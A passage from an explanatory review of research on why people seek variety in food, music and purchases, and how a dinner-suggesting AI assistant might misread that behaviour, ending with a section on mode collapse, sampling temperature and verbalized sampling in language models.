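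Still, the result doesn't establish that people wanted change for its own sake. They may have been curious whether a disliked song was as bad as they remembered. A longer list may have drawn their attention away from the best song, and people who have to choose 20 times in a laboratory may feel that they ought to use the whole list. But the result does suggest that if an assistant adds three mediocre recipes to three good ones to make its list look generous, some users may cook the mediocre ones.

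### How memory might come to favour the mixture

Bhargave (2009), in *Aspects of Experiences*, offers a possible reason for the gap between enjoyment and memory. The dissertation builds on the "snapshot" account of memory, in which people judge a past experience by the few moments that come to mind most easily. Bhargave found that parts of an experience that would normally have little effect on the overall judgment had more effect if they were novel, meaning that the person had experienced few things like them before. By this account, ten plays of one song might leave a listener with fewer distinct moments to recall than a mixed session would.

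Novelty can also make a bad moment count for more, though. Two of Bhargave's studies used annoying sounds. A strange and unpleasant stew could therefore weigh heavily in someone's memory of a week's dinners, so the theory doesn't imply that all variety improves the memory. Bhargave also found that people judged the quality of a product's features more accurately after common experiences than after unique ones. Someone who wants to learn which of two recipes is more reliable might do better to cook each several times.

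In the song experiment by Galak and colleagues, ratings during the session and afterwards agreed on whether the mix or the repeated favourite was better, so there was no reversal between enjoyment and memory. This was not a direct replication, because the mix contained only songs the listener had picked as favourites, whereas Ratner and colleagues included songs that people liked less. But it does suggest that memory doesn't always favour variety.

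It is also unclear how long the memory advantage lasts. Bhargave (2016) points out that most research on how people look back on experiences has measured their opinions immediately afterward, but people often decide whether to repeat an experience much later. A preference they express right after listening may be gone if an assistant asks about it a month later.

### Choosing for next week

People also tend to choose more variety when they pick several items in advance than when they pick them one at a time. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, had participants pick three snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who picked all three in advance, 64% chose three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who picked one on each day. This is the diversification bias, which appeared in the previous section with classical music and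 beach photographs.

In *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, Simonson and Winer (1992) found a similar pattern in supermarket checkout records. The records supported their hypothesis that shoppers who buy more yoghurt at once are more likely to include flavours they don't usually buy. But the same shoppers were also more likely to stay with their regular brands.

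Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, tested whether the extra variety was a mistake. They had 378 students choose one of six snacks, including Snickers bars, Oreos and tortilla chips, for each of three weekly classes. Students who chose all three at the start picked an average of 2.27 different snacks, compared with 1.61 for those who chose week by week.

The extra variety would have been reasonable if the students were hedging because they were unsure what they liked. But when students tasted all six snacks before choosing, the average was still 2.29. Students might also have wanted to find out what the other snacks were like, so Read and Loewenstein promised another group a sample of everything straight after the choice. That group averaged 2.14, which was not a reliable difference either. The students who chose weekly might have wanted variety but forgotten what they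 had eaten before. Reminding them barely moved the average, to 1.66.

The students who had planned ahead also changed their minds. When their snacks arrived in the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked whether they would rather have something else. Of the 37 who said yes at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes of mind would usually have led to more variety, since there were six snacks to choose from. The students could not swap, so they had nothing to gain by saying they wanted a different snack.

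Read and Loewenstein explain the bias in two ways. One is time contraction, in which people planning ahead imagine the gap between snacks as shorter than it is and so expect to be more satiated than they will be. A version of their model shows how this leads to a mistake. Suppose that q helpings of a snack are worth

a × q^r,

where a is how much the person likes the snack and r, between 0 and 1, shows how well the pleasure holds up after the first helping. In a made-up example, the favourite has a = 10 and the runner-up has a = 8. If the person eats both helpings at once, r might be 0.5. Two favourites are then worth 14.1 and one of each is worth 18, so the mixture is better. With a week between helpings r might rise to 0.98, and two favourites are worth 19.7. But someone who imagines the week as only a day or so might put r at 0.75. They would value two favourites at 16.8 and wrongly choose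 the mixture.

The order of the students' choices fits this account. Of those who planned ahead and chose two of one snack and one of another, about 65% put the single snack in the middle, as if they expected to need a break from the other. Only 28% of the comparable students who chose week by week had that order. In a second experiment, 122 graduate students made imaginary choices for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who considered the weeks first chose an average of 2.17 different snacks for the weeks. Those who had already considered the days chose 1.90, apparently because the comparison made them notice how long a week is. A third experiment, with real snacks, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically reliable.

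The other explanation is choice bracketing. People who make several choices together tend to pick a variety, even if they would pick the same thing each time when choosing separately. Read and Loewenstein tested this at Halloween with 38 children who visited two neighbouring houses. Thirteen children took two chocolate bars at one house, choosing between Milky Way and Three Musketeers, and all 13 took one of each. The other 25 took one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, and 12 of them ended up with two different bars. The sample was small, but the difference was large. A simple preference for change doesn't explain it, because a child who wanted a mixture could have got one just as easily from two houses.

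Later work supports the bias in some conditions. In the music experiment by Galak and colleagues, students who chose in advance picked 7.24 different pieces on average, against 6.67 for those who chose as they went. The difference is much smaller than in the snack studies, partly because the averages include the sessions without breaks. People who chose their photographs in advance also enjoyed them less, rating them −0.06 on the scale from −4 to +4, against 1.34 for those who did not. Galak and colleagues expect the bias to be absent when people have a strong habit or a clear favourite. For example, someone who drinks coffee every morning is unlikely to plan tea and juice for the next two Mondays.

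Fox and Semple (2024), in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, dispute that the extra variety is a bias. Their choice experiments and yoghurt purchase records fit a theory in which shoppers plan sensibly for tastes they can't predict. Under this theory, people who consume more slowly should buy more variety, as they did in the yoghurt records. They also found that what people bought and how they used it up were not consistent with diversification bias or variety-seeking.

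The disagreement may come partly from whether people have to decide in advance what they will eat each day. Read and Loewenstein's students assigned each snack to a date and could not swap. A shopper with four flavours in the fridge can still choose which to eat each morning, so the variety gives them flexibility. When someone asks for a week of dinners, an assistant could suggest ingredients for four different dishes and let the person decide each evening. If it fixes soup for Tuesday and curry for Wednesday, it is more likely to give them variety they no longer want when the day comes. Nobody in these studies was planning with an assistant, so this suggestion still needs testing.

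### Repeats are better than people expect

People also underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience they have had once. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) compared how much people expected to enjoy a repeat with how much others enjoyed one, in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, participants went through a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low every time, even when enjoyment did fall with repetition.

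According to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, which also covers O'Brien's studies, people who returned to the museum exhibit enjoyed both visits equally. In another study, people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and could then watch it again or see a different city. 92% chose the new city, and most would give up part of their payment to avoid the repeat, about 12% on average. Being offered the chance to pay might have suggested to people that the repeat was dull, but the few who had chosen to rewatch did not change their minds after getting the offer.

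O'Brien tested two explanations for why people underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience. They might fail to foresee that familiar things become easier and more pleasant to take in, or they might fail to foresee how much they will notice the second time. The evidence was stronger for the second explanation. People who have seen a film once, for example, think they have already seen what is in it. The size of the error depended on how complex the experience was, and the new details people discovered helped explain it.

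This gives an assistant a reason to suggest a favourite film, walk or recipe again, particularly a complicated one, which may have more left to discover. However, these studies mostly concern a second experience and provide little evidence about a tenth. In some cases, the alternative was no better than the repeat, so people who paid to avoid repetition wasted their money. In other cases, the new option may well be worth having.

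### Whether choosing variety is a mistake

The best argument that people are mistaken to choose variety they enjoy less comes from their own judgments, rather than from a theory of what they ought to like. Students who had planned three different snacks wanted fewer kinds when the snacks arrived. Listeners gave low ratings to songs they had just chosen over ones they liked more.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. People can report experienced utility at the time or afterwards. The paper proposes measuring the total utility of an experience in a way that accounts for how it unfolds over time, because people make systematic errors when they look back. These errors can lead people to prefer an option that is worse on the measures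 that matter to them. Studies that Read and Loewenstein cite found that the duration of past pleasure or pain had little effect on people's overall ratings of it. If ten pleasant minutes leave the same memory as an hour, someone who cares only about memories could choose the ten minutes without noticing a loss.

Variety that people enjoy less in the moment may still be worth choosing, because even a song that lasts a few minutes can leave a memory that lasts for years. People enjoy their memories, tell stories about them and use them to decide what to do next. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) argue that some consumers seek out new experiences to build an "experiential CV" because they want to use their time productively. Someone who finds a good restaurant on the first night of a holiday in Tbilisi, and eats there every night for two weeks, might enjoy every dinner and still regret not seeing more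 of the city. Ratings taken at each dinner would not reveal this. Trying other things also teaches people what they like, a benefit that a single evening's rating leaves out.

Both arguments are strong, but they apply best to different kinds of choices. The evidence that choosing variety is a mistake is most convincing when people choose familiar snacks in advance for fixed dates, because they learn little from the second-best snack and are unlikely to cherish the memory of it. The argument from memory suits holidays, concerts and other experiences people expect to look back on. It would be more persuasive with evidence that people still prefer the varied experience months later, and that they gain something from the memory beyond rating it higher. For an ordinary lunch, enjoyment at the time should probably count for most, unless the person would rather have the variety.

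### What an assistant would learn from each measure

An assistant has to learn from feedback how much variety to offer, and the kind of feedback it uses could determine how much it offers. Suppose a user plans Friday dinners with an assistant one month at a time. Risotto gives them 9 points of enjoyment, soup 8, curry 7 and salad 6, and after a week they enjoy a repeated dish as much as before. Each extra dish replaces one helping of risotto. The numbers in this table are invented.

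| Different dishes in four Fridays | Times the user requested this, out of 20 months | Average rating at dinner | Later rating of the whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.00 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.75 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.25 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.50 | 8.0 |

If the assistant learns from requests, it will plan four different dishes. If it learns from ratings at dinner, it will plan risotto every Friday. If it learns from what the person says afterwards about the month, it will plan three dishes.

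The four-dish plan is hard to defend here, although the user requests it most often, because the three-dish plan gives them both better dinners and better memories of the month. Choosing three dishes over one means enjoying each dinner 0.75 points less but remembering the month more fondly. The user has to decide whether that is worth it, since more data wouldn't settle the question, and they may decide differently for a holiday than for an ordinary month.

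Requests are a particularly unstable guide to how much variety people enjoy. Simonson's results suggest the same person would request risotto more often if they asked for one dinner each Friday. A designer who adds a monthly planner to an app could therefore see requests for variety rise, even though nobody's taste in food has changed.

Another weakness of ratings inside a chat is that people give a dinner suggestion a thumbs down before they have eaten the dinner. They are predicting how much they would enjoy it, and O'Brien's participants who made that prediction about a repeat guessed too low. An assistant that treats the thumbs down as a report on the meal may learn to avoid favourites the person would happily eat again. It should still respect the refusal that evening, but before it drops risotto from future plans, it could ask how the last one turned out.

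None of these experiments varied the wording of an answer, so they give no direct support for rephrasing a reply the user has already seen. To decide how much to vary the dinners themselves, the assistant could occasionally ask about the past month as a whole, as well as about single dinners. If the answers conflict, it could tell the user, "You gave the risotto your highest ratings, but you preferred the months with more variety. Which matters more to you for next month?"

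## Variety sought to impress others, hedge or feel free

Someone who cooks risotto on Monday and soup on Tuesday may still like risotto best and not be tired of it. They may have wanted to impress a colleague who came to dinner on Tuesday, bought ingredients for both because they couldn't tell what they would want, or ignored the assistant's suggestion because they dislike being told what to eat. Experiments with shoppers support all three explanations, which give an assistant less reason to rotate its suggestions than boredom would.

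### Choosing in front of other people

Ratner and Kahn (2002), in *The Impact of Private versus Public Consumption on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, ran three experiments on whether people choose more variety when others can see the choice. In one, participants picked five sweets to take home. Some believed nobody would see their selection, while others expected another person to judge how interesting or how rational it was. The more kinds of sweets people took, the more interesting and creative they expected to seem. In the first two experiments, people thought others would approve of a varied choice, which sometimes led them to choose more variety in public than in private.

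The effect of expected judgment depended on self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit whoever is watching. When participants in the last experiment received a social cue that it was fine to stick with their favourites, the pressure to choose variety in public disappeared. So at least some people who vary their choices in company would repeat a favourite if they thought nobody would mind.

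A varied choice doesn't impress everyone, though. In *Variety-Seeking and Perceived Expertise*, Sela, Hadar and colleagues (2019) told 212 people about someone who had bought 16 gourmet truffles, in either many flavours or only a few. People who knew little about truffles took variety as a sign of broad knowledge, and rated the buyer of many flavours as more of a connoisseur by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. People who knew a lot rated the buyer of few flavours higher, by 0.62 points, and took the narrow selection as a sign of discernment.

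The same difference appeared in what people chose. Sela and colleagues had 209 students each fill a gift bag with 12 truffles from 20 bowls, for a charity auction. Some tried to make the bag as attractive as possible, and others tried to make it show expertise. The researchers measured variety by summing the squares of each flavour's share of the bag, so a lower score means more variety. Twelve different truffles score 0.083, and two each of six flavours score 0.167. When trying to show expertise, novices chose more variety, which lowered their scores by 0.03, and experts chose less, which raised theirs by about the same amount. These shifts are modest, but they suggest an assistant can't assume that an audience always makes people want more variety.

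It is less clear whether people treat an assistant as an audience. In an online experiment, Almog (2025) found that concern about how others saw them led people to disregard AI advice and do worse at the task, even though others' opinions did not affect their pay. The experiment was not about variety, but it suggests that a user might reject a sensible suggestion because of who else will see them take it. If someone asks for six different dishes for a birthday dinner, the guests are a good reason for variety and the assistant should help, but it shouldn't conclude that the same person wants six different dishes in a week of eating alone.

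### Taking a hint from the menu

The way a choice is presented can also affect how much variety people pick. In the earlier bouquet example, building a set flower by flower gave more ways to end up with a mixture. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* uses this difference to explain much of what Mittelman, Andrade and colleagues found in *The Offer Framing Effect* (2014).

To test this, the researchers changed the number of ways to make a mixed set while keeping the method of choosing the same. In one study, 755 people directed three real five-cent donations to either or both of two charities. In another, 1,914 people chose an imaginary bouquet of three roses in one or two colours. Some people saw each ready-made set once. Others saw the same sets in every possible order, so mixed sets took up more of the display. Some of those who built their own set had to start with two matching items,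 which left fewer ways to make a mixed one.

| How people chose | Share of routes leading to a mixture | Chose a mixture (donations) | Chose a mixture (roses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made sets, each shown once | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Ready-made sets, every order shown | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| Built one item at a time | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Built, starting with two that match | 50% | 54% | 41% |

The number of routes explains essentially all of the difference for the donations but only part of it for the roses, because people who built a bouquet freely chose mixtures more often than people who picked from a display with the same share of mixed routes. People who saw more routes to a mixed bouquet were also more likely to think the experimenter expected a mixture, though this belief explained only some of their choices.

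The effect was larger among people with no favourite. In a study of 1,800 people choosing between raspberry and blackberry jellybeans, building the set raised the share of mixtures from 85% to 96% among those who liked both equally, and from 69% to 77% among the rest. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked another group to explain why they preferred one of two kinds of biscuit. An assistant helping with a week's menu could ask which dishes the person likes best, and why, before it shows any plans. The question may create a preference as well as reveal one, so the assistant should treat the answer as provisional.

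### Keeping options open

In *Modeling Choice Among Assortments*, Kahn and Lehmann (1991) modelled how people who are unsure of their future tastes choose a set of options from which they will later pick one. In their model, the set's value depends on how good its items are and how much flexibility they give as a group. They tested the model's assumptions in one laboratory experiment, and in another compared its predictions with those of earlier models.

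An example with two dishes shows why flexibility is valuable. Suppose someone is shopping for Thursday's dinner and has a 60% chance of coming home hungry and a 40% chance of having eaten a large lunch.

| Ingredients bought | Enjoyment if hungry (60%) | Enjoyment after a large lunch (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risotto only | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Soup only | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Both, deciding on the night | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

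Soup is worse on average, but having it in the house adds 2 points because the person can eat it on evenings when risotto would disappoint. The gain shrinks as the person becomes surer of what they will want. If the chance of coming home hungry were 95%, buying both would average 9.90 against 9.65 for risotto alone, and the extra 0.25 points might not justify buying soup ingredients that would usually go to waste.

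If an assistant instead alternates risotto and soup from night to night, knowing nothing about the person's lunch, the average falls to 6.4, which is worse than risotto every night. The example leaves out satiation, which could change the answer. Uncertainty about what someone will want is therefore a good reason to offer two dishes at once or ask how hungry they are, but little reason to switch the suggestion each night.

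### Resisting pressure

*Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments* (2006) mentions that people like large assortments for their flexibility and because they put fewer constraints on the decision. People who feel constrained may even vary their choices to prove that they can. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to win back a threatened freedom.

Levav and Zhu (2009), in *Seeking Freedom through Variety*, tested whether a cramped space would provoke reactance. Eighty students walked down an aisle either 7 or 3.5 feet wide and took three chocolate bars from a choice of six kinds. They took an average of 2.90 different kinds in the narrow aisle and 2.66 in the wide one. In a later experiment, 82 people chose five bars from nine kinds, averaging 3.67 different kinds in the narrow aisle and 3.15 in the wide one. The difference came mostly from people who scored high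 on a questionnaire about resenting restrictions, and those who scored low showed no reliable effect. This is the best evidence for reactance, since there is no obvious reason why careless or random choices would follow that pattern.

Levav and Zhu also let students give some of a $10 payment to charity. The 26 who donated gave about the same in total whichever aisle they were in, but those in the narrow aisle gave $2.93 to lesser-known charities, compared with $0.88 in the wide one. The narrow aisle had made students feel more confined without measurably changing their mood. In another experiment, everyone sat in the same five-foot aisle, and the researchers prompted some of them to think about being confined. Those students picked an average of 2.85 colours of highlighter pen out of three, compared with 2.62 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

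Levav and Zhu looked for a similar effect in real shops by analysing 94 million supermarket transactions from January 2006, using crowding as a stand-in for confinement. Purchases were more varied at crowded times in 67% to 73% of the 705 product categories, depending on how the analysis controlled for the time of day, and about half of these links were statistically reliable. Purchases of cigarettes and tinned fish were less varied at crowded times. The supermarket data are weaker evidence than the experiments because people who shop at busy times may differ from other shoppers in ways the analysis could not control for.

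A chat has no direct equivalent of a narrow aisle, but an assistant can give unwanted advice. Levav and Zhu cite earlier studies in which shoppers who received unsolicited recommendations tended to choose against them. If an assistant suggests risotto every evening without being asked, the user may pick anything else, and the log will look as if they like variety. Suggesting soup instead could meet the same resistance. It would make more sense for the assistant to wait to be asked, or to present the dish as an option rather than an instruction. The assistant can word suggestions carefully without changing the wording from day to day. None of these studies tested either remedy on an assistant.

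### When the adviser is an AI

A few consumer experiments have studied choices made with help from AI. Zhang, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, proposed that people feel less certain with an AI than with a human assistant, and choose more variety to regain a sense of control. In all three experiments, participants imagined shopping in a grocery store where they could tell either a service robot or a human what they needed.

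In the first experiment, 133 students chose between a bag of chocolates in five colours and a bag in one colour. In the robot group, 62% chose the mixed bag. Zhang and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, and found no significant preference in the human group. The experiment adds little, though, because the test statistic for the robot group, 3.40, is below the 3.84 that the usual two-sided test requires, and testing each group separately doesn't show that the groups differed.

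The second study is more convincing. Its 107 students picked seven yoghurts from seven flavours, and those who imagined a robot chose 4.22 flavours on average, against 3.37 for those who imagined a human. The robot group also reported more uncertainty about the service, at 4.65 against 3.88 on a seven-point scale, and more uncertain people tended to choose more flavours. The two groups' moods did not differ reliably. The pattern fits the proposed explanation, but the researchers measured uncertainty without manipulating it separately, so something else about the robot could have caused both the uncertainty and the variety.

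In the third experiment, 389 people rated whether they would prefer nine packets of crisps from three brands or from nine, with 7 meaning a definite preference for nine brands. When they imagined eating the crisps alone at home, the average was 3.39 with a human and 4.28 with the robot. When they imagined buying for a friend's birthday, the averages were 3.58 with a human and 3.45 with the robot, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people thinking harder about a purchase that matters more. But other people would also see and eat the birthday crisps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the occasion's importance from the effect of an audience.

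The participants imagined a robot that took orders, months before ChatGPT was released, and they did not talk to it or get advice from it. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years may not feel the same uncertainty. If the effect carries over, people using an assistant might choose more variety partly because they don't quite trust it. Explaining how the assistant arrived at a suggestion could then help them more than changing the suggestion.

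AI recommendations can also reduce variety-seeking. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by AI Recommendation*, found this in three studies that covered contexts such as music and shopping apps. The effect appeared only among people with strong identification, who wanted to keep a consistent identity and worried that the AI would misclassify them. A devoted jazz listener, for instance, might avoid playing a pop song in case the app starts treating them as a pop fan. The finding concerns recommendation apps, not conversation, but an assistant that remembers its users could cause the same worry. A vegetarian might not ask for a fish recipe for a guest if they expected the assistant to keep suggesting fish afterward.

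These results do not contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because an AI that takes an order is different from one that draws conclusions about the customer. Together they suggest that an AI's effect on variety-seeking depends on what people think it is doing.

A third line of research is about who wants recommendations. According to Columbia Business School, Sonia Kim and Donald Lehmann, who co-authored the 1991 model, ran four studies with over 1,000 participants and found that people who usually consumed the same things were less open to a recommendation service. To test whether past variety was the cause, they showed participants an imaginary week's menu with either a different main course each day or two meals repeated at random. Those shown the varied menu were more likely to want to try a meal-recommendation app, and the result was the same for clothes.

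Just noticing variety had a similar effect. Two groups heard the same five songs, and one group wrote a sentence about how each song differed from the others. That group was more open to a music recommendation service afterwards. People who found it hard to choose a song tended to be open to such a service no matter how varied their past listening had been.

Kim and Lehmann suggest that variety makes people aware of how many options there are, so they want help narrowing them down. If so, someone who turns to a recommender after a varied week may want fewer options, and ten new dishes would be the wrong response. People who choose to use an assistant for dinner ideas may also have had more varied diets than those who don't, in which case data from early users would overstate how much variety everyone else wants. However, the menus were imaginary, and the studies measured interest in a service,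 not how much variety people wanted from it.

If the AI makes the choice, the log may not show the user's taste at all. Matz, Horton and Goethals report in *The Basic B*** Effect* that when agents built on language models choose on people's behalf, each person's choices become less diverse and less distinct from other people's. An assistant trained on such records would learn partly from the agent's tendencies.

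### Four users with the same log

Suppose four people each alternate between risotto and soup for a month. Ana gets tired of risotto after one helping. Ben makes soup whenever his partner's parents visit, because he doesn't want them to think he can cook only one thing. Chloe keeps ingredients for both and decides at six o'clock. Dev would like risotto most nights, but his AI assistant keeps pushing it and he has started to resist. Their logs are identical, so a model trained only on the logs would treat all four as liking variety.

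| User | Reason for switching | A change that should reduce the switching | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Boredom | Longer gaps between dinners | Bring risotto back after a break |
| Ben | An audience | Eating without guests | Ask who is coming |
| Chloe | Doubt about what she will want | A steadier appetite or routine | Offer both dishes each evening |
| Dev | A wish for control | No unrequested suggestions | Wait until he asks |

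Only Ana clearly needs the assistant to change its suggestion from one evening to the next. Ben needs this when he has guests.

The assistant could look for these differences in its existing records, but the possible causes often occur together. Guests tend to come at weekends, when people also have more time to cook and may have eaten a larger lunch. The assistant could separate the causes better by changing one thing at a time with the user's agreement, for example by making no unrequested suggestions for two weeks. If Dev then goes back to risotto, pressure was probably the cause, although cold weather during those weeks could have the same effect.

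Asking is quicker, but "Why do you keep switching?" is a poor question. A student in Levav and Zhu's narrow aisle would probably not have mentioned the aisle, and Ben may not want to admit that he is trying to impress his in-laws. Questions about the situation, such as "Who's eating tonight?", "Have you had risotto lately?" or "Would you like one suggestion or a few?", are easier to answer truthfully. The last question also gives Dev some control, even if the assistant hasn't worked out that he wants it.

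An assistant should be equally cautious in interpreting a log full of repeated requests. The user may love risotto, or they may be afraid that asking for one fish recipe will change the assistant's profile of them. To find out, the assistant could offer to leave tonight's request out of its memory and see whether the user chooses something more adventurous.

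## How assistants come to repeat themselves and how they can be made to vary

One dinner assistant may suggest risotto five evenings in a row while another suggests five different dishes, even though neither designer considered variety. Part of the difference comes from chance in how the software picks words, and part from training that pushes a model towards typical answers.

### How chance enters a reply

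A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a score to every token that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T).

Here z(i) is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. T is the temperature, which the developer can set. The higher the temperature, the closer the options' chances are to equal.

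Suppose the choice is among three dishes, each a single token, and risotto scores 2, soup 1 and curry 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so risotto has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

| Temperature | Risotto | Soup | Curry | Chance that two requests get the same dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
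| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities. Even at a temperature of 2, someone who asks on two evenings has a 39% chance of getting the same dish twice, because the second draw doesn't depend on the first unless the earlier reply is in the model's input. Temperature changes how often the other dishes come up, but not which dish is most likely.

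### Why typical answers win

Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and usually on people's comparisons or ratings of replies (preference training). Models trained this way often show mode collapse, a tendency to give a few typical outputs where many would be valid. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and three replies all continued with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold.

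Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that ran the service-robot experiments) trace part of the problem to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to take in, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good replies. The paper calls this typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, it writes the reward that a reply y earns as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y),

where u(y) is how useful the reply really is, π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a new distribution π that earns a high average reward, but subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is known to be

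π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When the biased reward goes into this formula, the term α log π₀(y) becomes an extra power of π₀(y), which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to a power above 1. With γ = 2, base probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, the same figures as in the table for a temperature of 0.5. So a slight preference for typical replies can make a dish that was merely common in the base model crowd out others that are just as good.

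To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters still found the more typical reply more helpful on average, and the researchers estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that α is above zero. However, equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical, so the estimate could partly reflect real differences in quality. A designer also cannot put 0.57 into the formula for γ, because the estimate uses the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

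Preference training also can't be the only cause. The same paper measured how much one model's poems varied at each stage of training, on a scale where 100% would mean the poems were completely different in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so the larger loss came before raters' preferences had any effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) cite work by Karouzos and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. In that work, some models lost most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training. The fixed template that marks who is speaking in a chat also seems to matter. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that such templates narrow a model's output for open-ended requests.

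A collapsed model may still be able to vary its outputs. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write 1.1 million poems on 248 subjects in 15 forms. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral family began 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush", and the Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Yet every model rhymed thousands of different words. The top 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The human collection is a demanding comparison because it is far smaller and contains only work good enough to publish. A reader who sees only one of the models' poems might never notice the repetition.

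### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature counteracts the bias less well in practice than in the three-dish example, where a temperature of 2 would exactly undo a γ of 2. The bias acts on whole replies but temperature acts on each token, so a setting high enough to produce a different story also makes odd words more likely in every sentence. Yun and colleagues found that the narrowing they studied persisted at high temperatures.

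Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, saw something similar when they asked three models for a metaphor about time. With ordinary sampling, the models repeatedly compared time to a river. On questions with a single right answer, higher temperatures added unwanted variety, since any additional answer had to be wrong.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

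Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, needs no further training. The prompt asks for five jokes, for example, with the probability of each, and the software can pick one to show. According to the paper, a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests, so it answers "tell me a joke" with a stock joke but answers a request for a whole distribution with a spread of jokes similar to the one the base model learned. Models that had to name a single US state kept giving California and Texas. When the team asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities, the figures came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

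In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured diversity of a direct request. For each type of text, 30 annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and they noticed the difference too.

| What the prompt asked for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of five | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

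For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list rather than from adding probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports similar results for simple questions with many right answers. With GPT-4o, asking for all the answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones within 100 attempts, compared with 87.2% for the version with probabilities. With a small Llama model, the version with probabilities was slightly ahead, at 93.8% against 92.4%. A designer could reasonably start by asking for a plain list.

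Both the list and the basic form of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions, which had the model reason first or spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. However, the judge was another language model, which may share the usual bias toward typical text. On 40 questions with many right answers, precision stayed close to 100%. The tests used models from 2025, and the gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large in larger models as in smaller ones, so current models may gain more.

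Designers can get even more varied replies by asking only for those with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%, and diversity rises as the threshold falls. This is useful for stories, but an assistant asked for unlikely dinners would suggest dishes that are rare in its training text, and their rarity is no reason to think that the person eating them wants a change or would enjoy them more. The assistant would also write five suggestions for each one it showed.

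### Training towards a target

Diversity scores can make more variety always look better. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare a model with a target, such as the people it is supposed to imitate. They divide the chance that two of the model's replies to the same prompt match (the last column of the temperature table) by the chance that two of the target's match. A ratio of 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as the target does, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much. If the assistant gave matching dinners 77% of the time and the target's choices matched 39% of the time, the ratio would be about 2, and the assistant would offer half as many effective choices as the target.

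They tested four small models on three opinion surveys, asking each to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three models repeated themselves too much, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth started close to 1. In a second test on programming problems, two of the four varied more than human programmers did. This test used a looser measure of similarity, because two programs are almost never identical, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. So mode collapse depends on both the model and the task, and a designer who assumes that every model needs more variety will sometimes make things worse.

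Further supervised training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. With more than roughly 3,000 survey answers, every model stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on small amounts of data could move a ratio away from 1, though, and the model whose ratio had started close to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

The paper also proves a limit on the error. If C is the chance of a match, then

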